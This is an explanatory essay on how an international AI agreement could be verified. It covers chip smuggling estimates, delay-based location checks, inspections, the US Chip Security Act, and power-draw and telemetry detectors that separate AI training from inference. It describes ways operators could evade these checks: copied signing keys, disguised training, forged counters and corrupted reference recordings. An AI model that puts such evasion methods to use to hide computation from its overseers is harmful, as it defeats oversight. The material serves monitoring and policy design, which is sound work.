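No method will find every chip, so an agreement has to work despite some cheating. The scenario *AI 2040* argues that one could. It estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through large data centres and suppliers' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That post's author wrote some of the scenario's text, so the post isn't an independent review.

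In the 5-million-chip example above, the remaining 1.5% would be 75,000 chips. They would draw 105 MW and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. The scenario's argument, however, is about relative progress. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, calculates that a project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. It estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough.

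The estimate depends heavily on compute being the main limit. Kaplan's account of progress at Anthropic is evidence against this, because better algorithms have mattered more there than bigger runs. *AI 2040* also makes all AI research public, so a covert team could use everyone else's discoveries. To limit that risk, the plan relies more on added compute than on new algorithms for its progress. A reader of the project's blog also objected that China might gain simply because the agreement slowed the United States, even if the covert project never won, a motive the 10% figure doesn't cover.

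### The DeepSeek case

Little of this evidence may become public. For example, US officials alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite US export restrictions, but they published no technical evidence, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

That investigation, published on 12 November 2026, drew all its own evidence from models whose weights anyone can download. The investigators recovered traces of the weights' initial values and searched for hardware that reproduces those values. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper chips. The investigators confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one other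 model.

The match identifies the hardware that created the weights. It supports the allegation that Blackwell chips also did the training, but doesn't prove it, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges. It also doesn't show where the chips were, and some Chinese customers rent advanced chips in data centres overseas. Satellite images of DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia can't show which chips are inside. To show that a particular training run happened there, a government would need to publish further evidence, such as shipping records, staff testimony or inspection results.

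## Checking where AI chips are

The DeepSeek investigation did not establish which country the chips were in. Location verification means checking a chip's physical location through signals, attestation or inspection. Most work on it so far is meant to help enforce US export controls, because many restricted chips have disappeared after an apparently legal sale. An international agreement would need the same checks to confirm that declared chips stay at their declared sites.

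### How many chips go missing

By one estimate, smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026) cites the figure in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That many chips would fill one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a similar median of 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Many of these chips are more powerful than an H100, so the median equals about 660,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly a third of China's AI compute.

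The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in allegations from indictments and news reports, and assumed that these made up between 10% and 80% of the real total. It made a second estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales. The medians of the two estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both use a few of the same cases.

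Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the diverted compute in Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of it reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. No court has ruled on either case, and the missing chips may not have gone to China. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

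Long supply chains make it easier to divert chips, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade and government records to trace likely routes into China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

### Timing a reply

The most promising technical method, delay-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It has four steps:

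1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and returns the signature.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip's key produced it, and notes how much time has passed.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 travelling each way, so the chip is no farther away than

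5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km.

(Radio and laser links through air are about 50% faster. A verifier who suspects that the prover has one should allow 1,500 km.)

The chip may be much closer than that. Suppose it is 500 km from the server in a straight line, but the cable takes a 700 km route. The signal's round trip takes 7 ms, and if network equipment and signing add 3 ms, the server again measures 10 ms. The bound of 1,000 km is still correct, but it is twice the true distance. A verifier could subtract the usual network delay to get a better estimate, but the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound, because a prover with a faster connection would appear closer than it was.

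A fast reply is strong evidence that the signing key is nearby, because even a dishonest operator can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may not mean the key is far away, since the network could be congested or the operator could have delayed the reply.

A location check has to be more precise when the chip is closer to a country where it isn't allowed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, proposes that a chip's owner should be able to prove that the chip is not in China, which doesn't require an exact address. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 ms is clearly outside China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms, which leaves almost no room for network delay.

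Using several servers narrows the area. If two servers 1,500 km apart each place a chip within 1,000 km, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 450,000 square kilometres, or a seventh of either circle. Deliberate delay makes the circles bigger, but as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, the resulting range of possible locations can look suspiciously wide. More servers also help when one of them reports false measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working system that combines many measurements so that some false ones do not ruin the result. This would matter under an agreement between rival states, since neither would trust a network run entirely by the other.

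Delay-based location checks are cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that several dozen servers would be enough and that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than a dollar per chip for a million exported chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes GPS as much more precise but easier to fake. Developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

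### Locating the chip, or only its key

The timing test locates the signing key, which may not be in the chip being checked. If someone copied the key out of a chip, a decoy in Singapore could sign the replies while the real chip worked in China, and the server would locate the decoy instead. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. If every chip needs its own laboratory work, a smuggler with 50,000 chips may find the attack too expensive, but a flaw that let software extract the keys could defeat the whole system.

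Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. Their test makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. A server would record the chip's fingerprints for many challenges before it is sold, then later request one of them from the chip. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100%.

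The trial was too small to show that the method would work on a national stock of chips. Its results are compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in each check of 100,000 chips. Timing is a bigger problem, and for now it makes the fingerprint much better at identifying a chip than at locating it. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km of distance.

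### Inspections, attestations and vendor software

A government could also send inspectors, ask companies to declare where their chips are, or rely on monitoring software from the chip's vendor.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Timeliness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Low | Chips that are online and run the software | Near real time | Someone may copy the keys |
| On-site inventory | High, mostly labour | A few sites, often with a sample of chips at each | Day of the visit | Dummy equipment |
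| Company attestation | Very low | Whatever the company declares | Date of the statement | The company may lie |
| Vendor software | Low | Customers who run it | Near real time | Customers may disable or deceive it |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections and delay-based checks as highly effective. It rates video inspections as medium, partly because an operator could use AI to fake the pictures, and checks of export documents as low. The report comes from IAPS, which had already proposed delay-based checks for AI chips, so the high rating for those checks is not independent support.

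Delay-based checks reveal little about a chip that is still on a ship or in a warehouse. US authorities have covered part of that gap by secretly placing trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report that Reason quotes in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Inspectors need to know what they should find at a site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has records of what companies shipped to each buyer over the years, but usually not of what the buyer should have on site today. Without that information, an inspector who counts 9,000 chips can't tell whether that is all of them or whether 3,000 are missing.

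Inspectors also need to test the equipment. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants filled a site with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, looking for tampered labels, and making sure the machines work. Asking the machines for a signed reply would have been a good test, because a non-working replica has no key to sign with.

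### Why inspections should be random

An operator who knows the date of an inspection can bring chips back for the day or set up replicas. If the visit could happen at any time, the operator has to keep up the deception all year, which costs more and gives staff more chances to notice.

The choice of chips should be random too. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing and an inspector, who can recognise a replica, checks 50 serial numbers. If the inspector picks them at random on the spot, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

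1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

If the operator gets the list in advance, the chance of detection falls to almost zero, since the operator can make sure those 50 chips are there. Random sampling is also less likely to detect small diversions. With 100 chips missing, the same inspection would detect the diversion only about 40% of the time.

Inspectors can apply the same idea without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking users, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. If a tenth of the chips were missing, 20 requests would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip.

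### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, delay-based checks (which CSET calls ping-based) and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. CSET requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

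Only physical inspections and delay-based checks meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify, as Feldgoise told Tavenner. CSET rejects mail-in inspections, which seems at odds with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for random return requests. Short notice and random selection may explain part of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested either method against a determined smuggler.

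The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than the other method. The ranking therefore seems to hold across the costs and smuggling rates they varied, though a simulation can't show how well real smugglers would adapt.

CSET still describes the limitations of delay-based checks as serious and wants inspections to supplement them, especially for following up leads. A missing reply doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, since it may be in storage or under repair. If that were true of 2% of a million exported chips, BIS would have to investigate 20,000 chips in addition to any smuggled ones, with limited staff and outdated technology.

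According to the study, location checks would help by giving BIS leads to investigate and by making smugglers spend money on evasion. Feldgoise thinks the size of the deterrent effect can't be known. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips exported from the United States. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether someone has diverted it to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the Commerce Department would decide which kind to require. The options include facility inspections, company attestations and delay-based checks, according to Newsroom America's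 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines with those in the original bill of May 2025:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
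| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the March deadlines became law in December 2026, exporters might not need the basic mechanism until December 2027, and stronger ones could take until the end of 2030. These are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

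Rehman, who has no legal background and says the post is not deeply researched, also objects that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or short-notice. The wording still lets Commerce make them random. The choice between mechanisms probably matters more, since a company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also sign a false attestation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", though he said they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account is second-hand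 evidence from a supporter of the bill, but the H100 demonstrations also suggest that the basic technique works. Preventing chip owners from tampering with it is harder, and the association's doubts are more credible on that point.

The act is now part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. On 9 December the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

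### Nvidia's software and the fear of backdoors

Nvidia already has a tool that could do some of this. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later, two days before Huang's Senate testimony, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed. It would be less effective against a shell company that buys servers and never switches the software on, unless someone follows up on the missing reports.

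Chinese officials see such features as a security risk. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, after US lawmakers called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In response to similar fears, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that delay-based software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal the models, data or computations on the chip. It adds that chip companies already collect more sensitive information about their customers.

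That is a fair description of the timing test itself, which needs only a random number and a signature. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that a closed software update does nothing else. Some proposals also go further than reporting a location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would determine their own location and restrict their operation in forbidden places. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. China would have good reason to regard either as a kill switch that the United States controlled. If the two countries wanted location checks in an agreement, they would probably need to let each other inspect the code and rule out remote shutdown.

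### Where a chip is and who is using it

Critics' stronger objection to tracking, beyond technical feasibility, is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the same timing test in either case.

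Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, because US rules generally allowed this when the estimate was published in April 2026. On 16 November BIS issued a rule that covers some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. To enforce the rule, officials will need customer records from cloud companies and evidence of what the chips are doing.

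## Telling training from other work by power use and telemetry

A chip's power use can supply some of that evidence, because training and inference differ in their effects on a chip's electricity use, temperature and memory traffic. A verifier could therefore check a claim that chips are running only inference without reading the prover's code, data or weights. In tests on single chips and small servers, detectors have recognised training well, even when researchers tried to disguise it. It is much harder to estimate from a power reading how much computation took place.

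### Why training leaves a distinct trace

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it.

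*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the update as the easiest phase to recognise. The update involves little arithmetic for each number the chip fetches from memory, so the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting and the chip draws less power. On a recording of the chip's current, the update appears as a short dip at every training step.

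Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer token by token, at a rate limited by the speed of its memory. Prefill can look a lot like training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared jobs by how much arithmetic they do per byte of data moved, and 101 of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range for training. A detector therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

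### Counters on the chip and probes on the cable

Recent Nvidia chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Reading these counters doesn't slow the chip or reveal anyone's data. But the operator controls the software that reads them and could send the verifier false values or replay readings from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the detector wouldn't help against this.

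Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that would stop the operator from altering the counters, forging the messages that carry them or replacing the monitoring program. A cloud company that wants to know what its customers are running is in a better position, because customers control only the programs on the rented chips. It could use the counters now, which might help it meet the new US rules on remote access.

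A verifier can avoid forged readings by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current through its magnetic field, around a chip's power cable. The operator could still change what the chip does, but could not edit the reading without tampering with the probe. However, the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. The probe measures only current, but it takes millions of readings a second, compared with one a second in the counter study.

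An outside meter can also reveal activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the AI chip reported. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised training, because the disguises kept the main processor busy.

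### Twenty disguises and nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. Software read nine counters once a second and summarised each 30-second window in 166 statistics. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or other work.

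The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. However, it misclassified 3.1% of the non-training work as training, which would produce many false alarms at a large site.

The 98.2% covers all the recordings, including many disguised runs of kinds the classifier had seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp wrongly cite it as an average over disguises that were new to the classifier. To test unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left each of 20 kinds out of the classifier's training data in turn. Average detection was then 92.2%, or 95.2% without the two kinds designed by an evader who had studied the detector's inner workings. Detection fell below 90% for five kinds. The hardest to detect mixed small, infrequent updates into a stream of inference, and the classifier caught it only 42.6% of the time.

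The researchers developed the disguises over five rounds. In each round, the evader responded to the latest detector, and the researchers then retrained the detector on the new disguises. Some early disguises fooled the original detector more than 90% of the time. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught every further run of that kind, but a real prover would not hand over examples. In the last round, an evader who knew the detector's inner workings escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the detector. A verifier should therefore keep its detector secret and expect to update it.

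Spreading disguised training over several chips didn't help the evader. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it on average, even when that kind of disguise was not in its training data. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data in recognisable patterns, which give the classifier more signals to detect. This result is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the eight chips tested are still a very small cluster.

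### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp took 1,610 five-second recordings from a single Nvidia H200. The 930 recordings of undisguised work covered training and inference with 17 open-weight models, plus 25 kinds of non-AI activity. The other 680 covered four kinds of disguised training. On undisguised work with models it had not been trained on, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Accuracy fell only to about 95% when the sampling rate was cut 256-fold, so a verifier with a probe this close to the chip probably doesn't need very fast equipment.

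The detector was tested on each of four disguises after being trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the AI training under the three disguises that broke up, slowed down or diluted the usual pattern. It caught between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which combined dilution with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The update took up only about 1% of the recording, so it hardly affected the detector's statistics.

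They then added a rule that searches directly for the dip in power during an update, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on their own recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had not used for tuning.

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported slowdowns. If a frontier run slowed as much, the 29-day run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would take 40 to 94 days, which would give inspectors more time and make cheating more expensive. The LoRA disguise also limits what the prover can train, since it leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. It would probably be more useful for adapting an existing model than for building a new one.

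### Modelling only the permitted work

Both of these detectors learned from examples of training, so a prover might disguise training in a way those examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier models only the permitted work and investigates anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran a model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. A monitor scored five-second windows, starting one second apart, by how much they differed from recordings of that work. It flagged windows that scored above a threshold and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows.

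On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside permitted inference in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 fully recorded episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, although it had been given no examples of training.

It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served a model for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it served the model, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is still mostly unknown.

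An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor stayed in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor therefore suits an agreement that requires the prover to declare every workload. However, the verifier would need a recording of each kind of work, and a real operator might serve dozens of models and change them every month. Nobody has tested how well the method works under those conditions.

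Detectors that learn from examples of training have trouble with unfamiliar permitted work too. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all three test runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. The version trained without disguises mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed the best-hidden run. These results show that a detector with 97% accuracy on one set of recordings can fail badly on another, but they aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the recording equipment was set up differently and the rebuilt detector was less accurate than the original.

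### How a corrupt reference fails silently

The weak point of Kimpson's method is its reference recordings of permitted work. The method fits its model to some of these recordings and uses others to set the threshold at the score that 95% of permitted windows fall below. The verifier has to make the recordings on the prover's own chip, where a dishonest prover could run training at the same time.

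The recordings used to set the threshold contained 340 windows. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, which made up 5% of the enlarged set. Because the threshold is set at the top 5% of scores, it rose to the level of the training scores, and the monitor then detected none of the best-hidden run. The higher threshold also means fewer alarms on permitted work, so a verifier who watched only the alarms would think the monitor had improved.

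Contaminating the recordings the monitor learns from with examples of training also keeps it from detecting training, because it learns to treat training as permitted. When training made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor missed all of a separate, undisguised fine-tuning run.

Honest omissions can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idling and prefill out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. But when the threshold recordings included idling and the teaching recordings did not, the unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold up, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes without raising any false alarms.

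A verifier can test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running known training on the chip. This test would have exposed the monitor with the idling mistake, which flagged only 0.17% of such training, compared with 100% for a working monitor. It would not have exposed the problem with the 18 added windows, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training and missed only training that resembled permitted work. The test therefore has to use training that is as well disguised as the training the verifier is worried about.

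Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a rougher check, a reference taken from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Witnessing is hard because the verifier needs some other way to know what the chip is running during the recording. One option might be for the verifier to install the software. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a reference warhead have a similar problem, since they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

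### How much computation can a power meter rule out?

Recognising training doesn't show whether a run stayed below a limit such as 10^26 operations. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to estimate the number of operations from power use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how many hidden operations a power reading would fail to rule out, and finds that the number is large if the verifier has little more than a meter.

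The main difficulty is that different operations use different amounts of energy. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, each operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how precisely the chip represents numbers. Even at a fixed precision, the most energy-intensive numbers to multiply took roughly twice as much energy as the least.

Suppose that the prover declares some work, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that it ran at the declared precision. The bound uses these symbols:

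- C_dec is the number of declared operations, and C_hid the number of hidden ones.
- C_max is the most operations the chip could do in the period at the declared precision.
- h is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses, C_dec / C_max.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation.
- r_hid is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation.
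- ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, such as staying switched on.
- γ is how many times faster the chip can do hidden operations than declared ones.
- β is the amount of hidden work as a share of capacity, C_hid / C_max.

The energy limit comes first. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, including declared operations that cost r_high each. If they really cost r_low, the prover can spend the difference on hidden work, along with any uncertainty in the other energy:

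C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE] / r_hid.

Dividing both sides by C_max gives

β ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hid + ΔE / (r_hid × C_max).

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which is a share 1 − h of the period. This is the capacity limit:

β ≤ (1 − h) × γ.

Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines how much work the prover can hide. Declaring more work accounts for more energy use, which can mask undeclared work, but leaves less time for that undeclared work. The prover therefore does best by choosing h so that the two limits are equal.

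Take one second on an A100. The declared work uses 16-bit numbers, at which the chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and each costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which cost at least 0.51 picojoules per operation and run twice as fast, so γ is 2. The uncertainty in other energy is 41.2 joules. The limits are equal when the declared work uses 42.1% of capacity, or about 131 trillion operations. The energy available for hidden work is

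(2.19 − 1.10) pJ × 131 trillion + 41.2 J ≈ 184 J,

which pays for 184 J / 0.51 pJ ≈ 361 trillion hidden operations. The free time allows the same number:

0.579 s × 624 trillion per second ≈ 361 trillion.

Dividing by 312 trillion gives β ≈ 1.16, so the meter's readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are faster than the declared ones.

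This is a theoretical worst case and probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the prover has the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. The hidden operations that used the least energy were also multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing. If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider much more likely for frontier training, the bound falls to 0.66.

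The figure of 0.41 comes from an experiment with pairs of jobs that used nearly the same energy, one honest and one with hidden operations. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For a verifier who knows only the energy total and the declared precision, the worst case on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information lowers the bound. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

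| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran at the declared precision | 1.16 |
| Rerunning that work, at the prover's clock speed, shows what it costs | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two AI workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The figure of 0.059 holds only if every condition is met. No current method lets a verifier reliably observe the clock speed of a prover's chip, and without that measurement, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The condition about the resources hidden operations require rests on an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute. It makes the biggest proportional difference in the table, and it would no longer hold if a prover found useful work that required fewer resources.

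Even 0.059 may allow too much hidden work at a large site. If that figure held for 100,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, the hidden work could equal the full output of 5,900 chips, enough for 10^26 operations in about 196 days.

### Why the type of work is easier to establish

A probe can catch 99% of disguised training because it records the pattern of the current over time. Training has to keep updating the weights, and most attempts to blur that pattern slow training down or make it less effective. A meter can't rule out a whole chip's worth of hidden work because the bound uses only the total energy, and many combinations of low-energy and high-energy operations add up to the same total.

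The detectors were tested on disguises that a few researchers had thought of and programmed, so a 99% detection rate is good evidence about familiar disguises but doesn't guarantee that they would catch new ones. The bound, by contrast, allows for any hidden work consistent with the energy measurements, including work that no one would bother to do.

For these reasons, power readings suit an inference-only rule much better than a cap on operations. Any training violates an inference-only rule, so the verifier doesn't need to know how much took place. For a cap, the verifier could use a detector to establish when training happened and chip counts to set an upper bound on its size. For example, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trained for no more than 10 days in total could not have reached 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. This would work only if the detector missed very little training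 across the whole site.

### From one chip to a data centre

No published study seems to have tested these detectors in a real data centre. Both probe experiments used a single H200 hosted by Amodo, and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes another single-chip experiment. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips, all made by Nvidia, and disguised their workloads using standard AI software. Their results don't show how well a detector would work on the Huawei chips that many Chinese sites use, or against a government that writes its own low-level code.

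A meter where power enters a building measures the combined draw of thousands of chips, along with cooling and power equipment. This could make training easier to detect, because chips training the same model speed up and pause together. Their power swings add up in full, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. With 10,000 chips, the synchronised swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but independent fluctuations grow only about 100-fold.

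In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data. In their model, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and draw about 30% less power during the exchange. The detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training at a false alarm rate of 1%.

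The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid much training. With the strongest form of that disguise, training went undetected in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Some runs had a rhythm that stayed hidden in almost every recording, so watching them for longer helped little. If each recording had instead had an independent 27% chance of revealing the training, the detector should have caught nearly every run within a few hours.

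In a test on a model with 30 million weights, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. The increase may be quite different for a frontier model.

The larger uncertainty is whether real sites behave like the simulation. Its training pattern draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference pattern and haven't checked it against real recordings. Some permitted work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, is also regular enough to set off the detector, and permitted fine-tuning might set it off too. Batteries or similar equipment could flatten the load before it reached the meter. An operator might have an innocent reason to install them, since Imperial College London's *AI Data Centres in Power Grids* notes that rapid swings in power use from AI training can disturb the grid. The verifier could put a second meter between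 the batteries and the chips.

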